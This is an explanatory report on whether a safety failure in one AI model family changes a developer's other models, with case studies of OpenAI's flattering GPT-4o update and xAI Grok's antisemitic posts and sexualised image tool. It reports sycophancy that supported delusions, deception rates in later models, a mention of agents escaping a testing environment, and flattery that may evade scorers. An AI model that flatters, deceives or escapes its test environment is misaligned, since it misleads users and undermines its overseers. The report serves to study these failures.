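# How a safety failure in one AI model family affects the same developer's other models

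## What counts as spillover between a developer's products

An AI developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic usually runs several models and services at once. An incident is an event in which one of them causes harm or acts in a way the developer had meant to prevent. The developer normally repairs the product that failed. Spillover is any change in the developer's other products that would not have happened without the incident, such as an extra test for a model that was not involved or a release delayed while reviewers look for the same fault. A change that comes after an incident may not be spillover, because developers revise their safety checks all the time for many reasons.

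A company's products often share parts, so a fault found in one may also be in another, where nobody has looked for it yet.

### How a developer ends up with several model families

Most language models begin as a base model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. That training is expensive, so developers reuse each base for several models. They train it further into a chat assistant, then perhaps into a coding agent, and make smaller versions that cost less to run. Models that come from the same base or training programme make up a model family, and they usually share a name. Developers start other families separately for products that need a different kind of model. OpenAI, for example, has offered text models called GPT, image generators called DALL-E and a video generator called Sora.

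A product line is a model family, or a service built on one, with its own releases and responsible team. If one line has an incident, the developer's other lines that were not involved are its sibling lines.

A developer's models vary in how much they share. Two assistants built on the same base model inherit whatever it learned, including its faults. An image generator and a chatbot may have different base models but still run on the same servers, behind the same filters. Models may also share training environments, the simulated tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning. Software scores a model's attempts at these tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the scoring in one environment rewards a bad habit, every model that trains there can pick it up. A developer may also have the same safety staff test every product line and apply the same approval rules to every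 release.

### Where a change would show

Three things could change in a sibling line, and outsiders can see some of them much better than others.

Safety spending means the money, staff time and computing power that go into testing, monitoring or restraining models. It is the hardest to observe because developers do not normally break this spending down by model. Outsiders rely instead on hiring notices, announcements of new teams and occasional pledges, though a pledge does not show that the developer spent anything.

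A release gate is a condition that a model must meet before its developer trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. Changes to gates are the easiest spillover to trace, because many large developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists the risks they test for and the safeguards each level of risk requires. Anyone can compare two dated versions. Developers also publish system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe its evaluations, which are tests of what it can do or how it behaves. A new evaluation in a sibling model's next system card is about the best public evidence of spillover available, though the reason for adding it may still be unknown.

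Internal review covers the checks, sign-offs and investigations a developer carries out on its own models. Outsiders learn about it from published post-mortems, former staff, and documents that courts or regulators force the developer to release. Most of that material concerns the product that failed, so a developer could double the length of its review for another of its models without outsiders knowing.

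### Three routes, and one effect in the other direction

Spillover happens most simply through a resource that several product lines share. When the developer repairs that resource, all of those lines change, whether or not anyone meant to protect them. A testing environment can be such a resource. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) mentions a testing environment that OpenAI agents escaped in July 2026, in the Hugging Face incident.

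Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, does its engineering in public, so its records give some idea of how often repairs are made in a shared layer. Pope and Sillito (2026) traced what its engineers changed after incidents between 2015 and 2025. Of 1,495 software changes that followed from incident reports, 53.6% were made to a single repository, which holds the configuration of Wikimedia's servers, compared with 11.6% of a sample of 458 other changes. The edits to that repository were mostly small, with a median of six lines, and most often adjusted monitoring, alerts, logs or a database. Wikimedia is only one organisation, and it is not an AI developer. A change to a shared repository can also concern only one service, so the figures show where the repairs were made but not whether every service got safer.

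A failure can also lead the developer to rewrite a routine for all its teams. A routine is a repeated way of working, such as a checklist or an approval step, that an organisation follows regardless of who holds the job. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how organisations change routines by using them more when they have met a target and less when they have failed, and by searching among alternatives. If a sibling line's team has used the old checklist without trouble, it has no reason of its own to drop it unless somebody counts the other team's incident as a failure of the checklist.

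The remaining route is pressure from customers, courts or regulators. A customer who buys three products from one developer can demand assurances about all three, and a legal settlement can bind the whole company. A laboratory experiment suggests that outside criticism can make people look further for solutions. Banerjee, Lampel and Bhalla (2019), in *Two Cheers For Diversity*, gave teams a repetitive number puzzle with two simple rules and did not mention a hidden rule that made the work far quicker. Among teams that saw only their own results, 28% found the hidden rule. Among teams that were told they were doing poorly compared with others, regardless of their real performance, 87% found it. However, a bad ranking in a puzzle is very different from a lawsuit, so the result may not apply to developers facing legal pressure.

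An incident can also make the developer's other models worse off. If the same safety staff serve every model family, the weeks they spend on the failed product leave less time for testing the others. At Wikimedia, Pope and Sillito found that tasks arising from incidents had an average of 4.4 people following them, against 2.5 for other tasks, and stayed open for a median of 68 days, against 29. These figures don't measure how long people worked on the tasks or what they would otherwise have done. Still, incident work seems to occupy more people for longer, which could easily cause negative spillover in a company with one small safety team.

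### Why lessons tend to stay where the failure was

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, gives the standard account of how organisations look for solutions. Search starts when performance falls short of a target. As Banerjee and colleagues summarise the theory, managers first try small departures from current practice, which are cheap and not very risky, and move further from it only if those fail. *The search environment is not (always) benign*, by MacAulay, Steen and Kastelle, quotes a version by the management scholar Henrich Greve, in which search is also at first local to the unit where the problem occurred.

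A local fix is a repair confined to the product that failed. If it works, the investigation ends, and the better it works, the less reason anyone has to ask whether the developer's other models are affected.

*Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) describes a team at a large technology company that in 2018 had finished its report on a failure affecting millions of users. A configuration change had triggered the failure, and the team recorded the lesson as "configuration is code". Its members then argued about what that lesson meant for the company. Engineers had fixed the specific faults, but configuration changes kept causing incidents, and nobody could say whether the organisation had learned anything. Sillito and Pope also examined 13 incident reports from various companies and found 50 stated lessons, 29 of which came with at least one planned action. These findings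 are preliminary, and some planned actions may have been recorded elsewhere.

The theory of near-first search has critics. Banerjee and colleagues cite the 28% of teams that found the hidden rule without prompting as evidence that some people search far afield from the start. MacAulay and colleagues, who studied a large mining company, found that rivalry between people in equivalent roles could make searching close by feel risky, leading them to look elsewhere. Teams working on sibling models at one company are peers of this kind, so a team in trouble might rather borrow an idea from outside than go to the other team.

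Even if somebody draws the general lesson, it still has to get from one unit to another. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, measured how hard that is. He collected 271 questionnaires about 122 transfers of 38 practices inside eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. For each transfer, he approached the unit that had the practice, the unit that was to receive it and a third party. He asked about nine possible barriers and the difficulties at each stage, from the decision to transfer through to routine use. He then used canonical correlation, which finds the weighted sum of barriers and the weighted sum of difficulties that correlate most strongly. The two sums correlated at 0.87.

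The weights are the interesting part, since a larger one means that the barrier counts for more. Three barriers stood out:

- The receiving unit lacked absorptive capacity, that is, enough prior knowledge to value and apply the practice (0.54).
- Causal ambiguity: people could not say exactly why the practice worked (0.34).
- The two units had an arduous relationship, distant and laborious to communicate across (0.33).

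The receiving unit's lack of motivation got a weight of only 0.18, and the source's only 0.05, although managers usually blame jealousy, turf or a dislike of other people's inventions. Unexpectedly, units that were good at holding on to routines had more trouble, perhaps because they first had to unlearn what they already did. If the same is true at AI developers, a disciplined sibling team could be harder to change than a sloppy one.

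The study is correlational, it misses transfers that companies abandoned, and gaps in the answers left only 87 questionnaires for the main analysis (the same three barriers were strongest in a second analysis of 142). It also concerns good practices, so applying it to lessons from failure is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. Causal ambiguity may be the worst of the three barriers for AI, because engineers can often show that a model misbehaves without being able to say which part of its training is responsible. That leaves it unclear what the sibling model's team should change. Tailoring the lesson to the sibling may not help. Jensen and Szulanski found in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices* that adapting a practice made it harder to transfer across borders, the opposite of what they had expected.

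Barkett and colleagues argue that the division of labour in AI companies keeps safety information from the people with authority to act on it. They draw analogies with the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters and cite the public departures of safety researchers. They do not measure how often safety information fails to reach those people.

### An example with numbers

In a hypothetical case, a developer's chatbot has an incident in June. The safety review of the developer's coding model, which belongs to a different model family, took 20 days before June and takes 30 days afterwards. The extra 10 days are not necessarily spillover.

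But similar coding models at developers that had no incident also went from 20 days to 26 over the same period. These models are the comparison group: similar products not exposed to the incident, which serve to estimate what would have happened anyway. The estimate of spillover is the sibling's rise minus theirs:

(30 − 20) − (26 − 20) = 4 days

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that without the incident, the sibling's review would also have grown by 6 days. Nobody can check this assumption directly, and it could be wrong for several reasons.

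A change in a developer's other products after an incident may have causes besides the incident, such as growing capability. Suppose that after a June incident in another model family, testing time for the developer's coding model rose by 4 days more than it did for competitors' models. If the coding model had also improved more than its competitors, and needed 5 more days of testing for that reason alone, the incident itself shortened testing by 1 day. Or the developer may have decided in March to add a review step from July. Dated documents help a lot here, since a plan from March cannot be a response to an incident in June.

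The comparison can also underestimate spillover. If one of the supposedly unaffected developers had a safety failure of its own, its reviews would lengthen too, and the estimate of 4 days would be too low. The estimate would also be too low if competitors read about the June incident and tightened their checks. If that accounted for 3 of their 6 extra days, the background rise would be only 3 days and the spillover 7. Because there are only a handful of large AI developers to compare, one unusual company can change the estimate by days.

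Finally, a review can take longer without being more careful. For example, the same checks on the coding model will take longer if half the reviewers are busy with the chatbot.

### How little developers disclose

Real cases rarely come with figures like these. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures drawn mainly from news reports. In 2023 its editors began tagging reports that contain an official response from the system's developer or deployer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. The editors had tagged responses to only 48 of them, or 5%.

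The 48 incidents had 163 tagged reports, and 97% of those did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or lawmakers, or a quotation that a journalist had requested. Five of the reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. They include Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and Google's statement about inaccurate historical images from its Gemini chatbot. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies said in these statements that they intended to improve, but not what they had learned or would do differently. Even these statements therefore cannot be used to trace changes in a developer's other models.

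The database relies heavily on English-language media and does not represent AI incidents in general. A developer that gave no public response may also have changed its other models without announcing it. Richards and colleagues found a tentative pattern in which a developer's response depends on who was harmed. Microsoft responded to Tay with a blog post, but when a later incident harmed an organisation and not just individual users, it opened an official investigation within a month.

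### Five conditions to test

Theory and these scattered figures suggest five conditions under which a failure in one model family should change the developer's other models. Cases that lack one of these conditions are especially useful.

1. A shared cause. The fault lies in something that both lines use. If siblings change even where they have no such thing in common, a rule or outside pressure is the likelier explanation.
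2. A rule written for the whole developer. A release gate that covers every model applies to the sibling without anybody having to persuade its team.
3. Someone with authority over both lines, who can hold up the sibling's release. The head of the team that failed can usually do no more than send a warning.
4. A diagnosis that treats the fault as general. Engineers can describe the same event as a bad setting in one update or as a kind of behaviour that the company's tests do not catch. A bad setting gives the sibling's team nothing to do.
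5. Outside pressure, from customers, courts or regulators who ask about the company's other products as well as the one that failed. This will be the hardest to isolate, because pressure can also be what produces the rule, the authority or the diagnosis.

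## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and its later release checks

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using every week. The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that the new version was flattering people and agreeing with them far too readily. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

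Most of what outsiders know about the decision to release the update comes from two posts by OpenAI. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term user feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good report on a service outage.

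### Why the checks passed it

OpenAI turns a base model into a ChatGPT model through supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then reinforcement learning using scores from several reward signals. The April update combined changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

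OpenAI called this an early assessment, and there are other possible causes. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested several model families at successive stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally added the most social flattery, such as validating whatever the user had done. This suggests that dropping the thumbs-up signal would not remove all flattery, though it doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation, which was about the difference between two versions of one model.

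Before launch, OpenAI had the following evidence about the update:

- Offline evaluations, in which the model answers prepared questions on things like maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results with the old one. The users seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off. Nobody had told them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.
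- The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly checked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination (made-up facts), but used those results more to track progress than to stop releases.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

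The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and a model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will do well in a trial that counts them. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on a prepared test or users' immediate approval, but OpenAI followed the users' feedback instead.

OpenAI later called its decision to launch the wrong one. The critical article *Perils of presence* has the blunter headline that OpenAI "overrode concerns of expert testers". That describes the decision fairly, but it makes the testers' concerns sound more definite than they were by OpenAI's account. A comment that the model seemed "slightly off" is weak grounds for delaying a launch if the rules don't say that such impressions count.

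### What OpenAI promised, and for which models

The April post was mostly about repairing GPT-4o. The May post was about how OpenAI releases models, and its promises had a wider scope.

| Promised change | Date | Models covered by the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Change training and system prompts to reduce flattery; add guardrails for honesty | 29 April | GPT-4o |
| Let more users test before release; widen the evaluations | 29 April | Unclear: general wording in a list of fixes for GPT-4o |
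| Offer a choice of default personalities | 29 April | ChatGPT |
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch | 2 May | Each launch |
| Add flattery tests to the release checks | 2 May | All models that go through those checks |
| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | 2 May | Any model offered to users |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" trial before launch | 2 May | Some launches |
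| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test better against the Model Spec | 2 May | New versions of ChatGPT, as far as the wording shows |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | 2 May | All models in ChatGPT |

OpenAI's most important commitment here was to block launches based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". That rule could have stopped the April update.

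The rule's scope is less clear. OpenAI wrote "each launch", but in a post about how it updates the models in ChatGPT, and it did not mention image or video products. It also gave no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what score or how much unease among testers would stop a release.

### Flattery scores for GPT-5, and then none

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a pair of main models. The fast one, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. The April failure did not involve the reasoning line, so later changes to that line can show whether the failure affected OpenAI's other models.

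OpenAI tested gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking for flattery. The sycophancy section of its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) opens with the GPT-4o episode, which makes this the best-documented spillover in the case. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, with lower scores meaning less flattery. In early trials with real users, flattery was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

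OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the old version and adjusting the system prompt, a change it said has less effect than further training. For the GPT-5 models, it addressed the problem during training by scoring answers for flattery and using the score as a reward signal.

These figures don't show how bad the April update was, because the GPT-4o in the comparison was the latest version, not the withdrawn one. OpenAI also gave no score for o3, so the reasoning line has no earlier score for comparison. Training a model on a flattery score may also teach it to flatter in ways the scorer misses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, though he grants that subtler flattery is a big improvement in the short term.

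OpenAI published less about its flattery testing after August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) report no flattery score. The contents of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and *GPT-5.6* (2026) list no section on flattery. OpenAI may still run the test on every model without publishing the result.

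Deception, which the blocking rule names, is easier to track. OpenAI reported deception in 1.6% of real traffic for GPT-5.2 Thinking, down from 7.7% for its predecessor, but the rate on impossible coding tasks rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. In another test, OpenAI asked about images it had removed and demanded answers in a strict format. The model made up an answer 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI attributed this partly to the strict format and called some of the coding behaviour arguably benign. It released the model, so a worse result on a behaviour test does not automatically block a launch, and OpenAI still has to judge which results matter.

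### Tests for emotional reliance

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future model releases. This wording is broader than anything in the April post and makes clear that later models must undergo the tests.

The scores below show how often a model's answers stayed within OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance, with 1 as the best possible score. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the tests, so the scores do not represent ordinary use. It also changed the tests over time, so only scores in the same row can be fairly compared.

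| System card | Default chat model (previous version) | Reasoning model (previous version) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | 0.976 (0.507) | not reported |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 0.945 (0.986) | 0.785 (0.812) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 0.938 (0.945) | 0.955 (0.785) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | 0.992 (0.952) | not covered |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Sol 0.961, Luna 0.965 (0.989) | not covered |

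The first row comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The 0.507 is the reliance test score for the default model of August 2025, the direct successor to GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model with a flattery test, but the reliance test did not exist yet, and the model scored poorly when OpenAI later ran it.

OpenAI's improvements to the default model took about two months to fully reach the reasoning model. OpenAI updated the default model on 3 October, but in November GPT-5.1 Thinking still scored 0.785 on emotional reliance and 0.684 on mental health, where the October default model had reached 0.944. The reasoning model caught up in December, scoring 0.955 on emotional reliance and 0.915 on mental health. The gap was publicly visible because the November addendum showed the new test results for both lines side by side.

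OpenAI later reused tests built for one model on others. For GPT-5.3 Instant, it built versions of its tests in which a simulated user keeps talking to the model and adapts to its answers. It then used them on its reasoning line, as it reported in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, and on a model meant for coding and office work, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an exception. OpenAI ran the reliance test on Astra, which did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and contact their users by text message, email and Slack. The appendix on dots has new tests for manipulation by outsiders and for overstepping permissions, but none for emotional reliance. OpenAI relied on Astra's result instead. This seems a weak substitute, because an assistant that texts people first might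 well create a different kind of attachment from one that waits for a question.

OpenAI has also released models with lower scores than their predecessors. Both GPT-5.1 models scored lower on emotional reliance, and OpenAI said it was investigating. In early trials with users, the reasoning model had improved, while the default model may have got worse. The self-harm score of the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released it after finding no increase in bad responses in trials with users.

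That looks uncomfortably like April 2025, when OpenAI also gave a reassuring user trial more weight than a warning before launch. This time, though, OpenAI used the trial to look for harmful answers as well as signs that people liked the model. The new model also scored better than a version from May, which scored 0.852. Without a published threshold, we can't tell whether the model comfortably passed the release check or OpenAI waived it.

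### Sora 2 and its video feed

These tests spread only to text models. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, with an app for scrolling through a feed of generated clips. The pre-launch tests in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) covered sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism. OpenAI used thousands of hostile prompts to measure how often its filters stopped unsafe videos and how often they let harmless ones through. The share of unsafe videos stopped ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm.

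The card contains nothing like a test for flattery, reliance or compulsive use, and OpenAI did not mention the blocking rule from May. A flattery test would make little sense for a model that doesn't converse. But the app shared a risk with the April update, because a feed can also give people what pleases them at the moment rather than what is good for them. The nearest safeguard was a default limit on continuous scrolling for teenagers, which OpenAI did not specify, according to SecurityBrief UK.

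OpenAI built Sora 2's filters on lessons from the first Sora and on protections developed for DALL-E and GPT-4o's image generator. These filters carry over easily because all of these products need to block prohibited images. Newsio's *OpenAI's Sora 2 is putting safety and censorship to the test* (2025) still described complaints that OpenAI was again moving too fast for its safeguards to keep up, after clips of characters such as Pikachu and SpongeBob spread online. The product closed in April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025).

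### How much the April update explains

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the episode. It had removed the model when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but restored it to paying subscribers within days after they protested. In October 2025, clinicians working with OpenAI judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. By then OpenAI was redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models, but it still offered GPT-4o.

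On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself on 11 April, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update was released, so his parents' case concerns how GPT-4o behaved in general, and restoring the earlier version would not have addressed their complaint. Seven more suits over GPT-4o followed on 6 November, four of them over suicides.

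OpenAI said it introduced the blocking rule and the flattery test because of the April update, and it announced both in May, before any of these suits. The case that the update caused these two changes is therefore strong, even if staff had been discussing flattery beforehand.

The reliance tests are harder to attribute. OpenAI already had people researching the subject in May 2025, when it wrote that the April episode had shown it how many users sought deeply personal advice. In the GPT-5 system card of 7 August, it said it was developing evaluations for emotional dependency, so the plan is older than the Raine lawsuit. That suit may have sped up the work or brought it more money and staff. The November suits can't explain the tests, because OpenAI had already made them standard in October. In its October post, OpenAI mentioned neither the April update nor any lawsuit. The reliance tests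 would probably have come anyway, with the April failure and the Raine case mainly affecting how soon.

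## Grok's text failures of 2025 and its image tool

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a chatbot called Grok. People can talk to it privately in an app or on its website, and it also has a public account on the social network X, where it replies to posts in front of everyone. xAI has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since 2026. Grok had two serious failures in text in 2025, in May and July, and around the turn of 2026 users made sexualised pictures of real people with its image tool. xAI announced repairs each time, so we can check whether the repairs to the text side did anything for the images.

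### The "white genocide" posts

In May 2025 Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. Editing these instructions takes no retraining, so a change can quickly fix or break a chatbot.

xAI did not disclose who had made the change or what it was, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok itself told users that its prompt had instructed it to accept the story as real, but chatbots often make up explanations of this kind.

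xAI already had a review process for prompt edits, and whoever made this one got around it. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out, the company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. So the same stated cause had come up twice in three months, in the same product.

### The antisemitic posts

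At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that feeds into Grok's account on X. The update was live for 16 hours. Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some posts and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. xAI said, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that the update had brought back old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, so it adopted the views in extremist ones.

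xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", a line quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. It froze the X account but left private chat running, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* noted, which fits that diagnosis.

Two other facts fit it less well. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI edited Grok's public prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (Maginative) reproduces a 12 July post in which Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's political extremes through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level.

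Whether the fault lay in the base model or in old code on the X side matters for xAI's other products, which could share a bad base model but not the old code. The official explanation was also the one that required the smallest repair, as the theory of local search would predict.

### What the repairs covered

| Repair | Announced | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Publish system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, for public comment | May 2025 | The wording of Grok's prompts |
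| Extra checks so that staff cannot change the prompt without review | May 2025 | Edits to the prompt |
| A team to watch for bad answers that automated systems miss, 24 hours a day | May 2025 | Grok's answers |
| Block hate speech before Grok posts | July 2025 | Grok's posts on X |
| Remove the old code and restructure the system around it | July 2025 | The Grok bot on X |
| Publish the new system prompt | July 2025 | The wording of the prompt |

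The hate speech measure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). xAI never specified the extra checks on prompt edits.

The May repairs did badly in an early test in July. xAI openly added and published the "politically incorrect" line, so publication did not prevent it. The round-the-clock team, if it existed by then, did not stop the posts for 16 hours. The old instructions came in through a code update, which a check on prompt edits could easily miss.

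### The image tool at launch

xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that Rankin (2026) describes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then began asking Grok to undress photographs of real women and children, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

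The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* mentions an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in total. At least 23,000 were child sexual abuse images, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images, but that claim does not cover pictures of people in underwear or bikinis, which made up many of the images.

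Regulators are still trying to establish what risk assessment, if any, came before the launch. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X has filed three annual reports. Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok, although it was built into the platform, and that in one of them X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

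Virginia calls the tool's restrictions minimal. It alleges that xAI, in its published prompt materials, told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. It also alleges that xAI removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections.

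### Why a check on prompt changes would miss this

A reviewer of a prompt change checks whether the edit was approved, and perhaps whether its wording matches company policy. The image tool's prompt had no unauthorized edit to find. If Virginia quotes the prompt correctly, xAI itself had published the permissive lines. A reviewer would probably have passed them, since the company was advertising a mode for explicit content.

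Besides the prompt, the model's training and the filters that screen requests and finished pictures help determine what an image tool will make. A developer can loosen either without changing the prompt.

To catch the problem before launch, someone had to test whether the tool would undress a person in an uploaded photograph, and have the power to hold the release if it did. OpenAI's rule that bad behaviour in testing can block a launch is a check of this kind, at least on paper, but none of xAI's repairs from May or July was. Virginia's lawyers later quoted the prompts that xAI had published.

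### What regulators and courts have done

The British case is the best documented. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Mann (2026) reported in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that one question was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, as the Online Safety Act requires. That duty is close to a release gate imposed from outside the company. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for a breach.

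The Act applies to X as a platform, but Ofcom could not use it to investigate the creation of illegal images inside the standalone Grok service. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom declared xAI outside its jurisdiction for this case on 3 February, and then planned to audit X and Grok using accounts run by its own researchers. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content and of users' complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no decision yet on whether X broke the law and another update due before the end of the year.

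The European Commission questioned X about Grok three months before the image launch. On 19 September 2025 it sent a request for information that covered the antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. The Commission opened its formal case on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and submitted a report before deploying them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

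In the United States the pressure has come mainly from states, cities and private plaintiffs:

- On 16 January 2026 California demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing the images, days after opening an investigation, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) sets out. In February the state was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, and the investigation was continuing in April.
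- On 23 January a coalition of 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI stop generating such images and remove those that remained, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).
- The same day, plaintiffs filed a class action in federal court in California. They allege that xAI knew the danger and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).
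- On 24 March the City of Baltimore (2026) sued SpaceX, xAI and X under its consumer protection ordinance.
- On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued under their own consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and a court order against further ones.

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an investigation in February, and Canada and Brazil had investigations under way in April. Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors.

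By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. In August 2026, it put its probable litigation costs at more than $350 million (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). Both sums also cover unrelated disputes, and neither is safety spending, but they give some idea of the financial risk to a company whose safety team had reportedly numbered two or three people.

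### What xAI changed afterwards

xAI's early response was to stop non-paying users from generating or editing images. Virginia's complaint is that this "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January the company announced limits on image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026).

These limits did not block all such images. In February Reuters got Grok to produce sexualised images of people even after telling it that those people had not consented, and in April NBC News found that Grok was still generating such images publicly. Virginia alleges that users could still get around the limits on X by using the standalone app and website.

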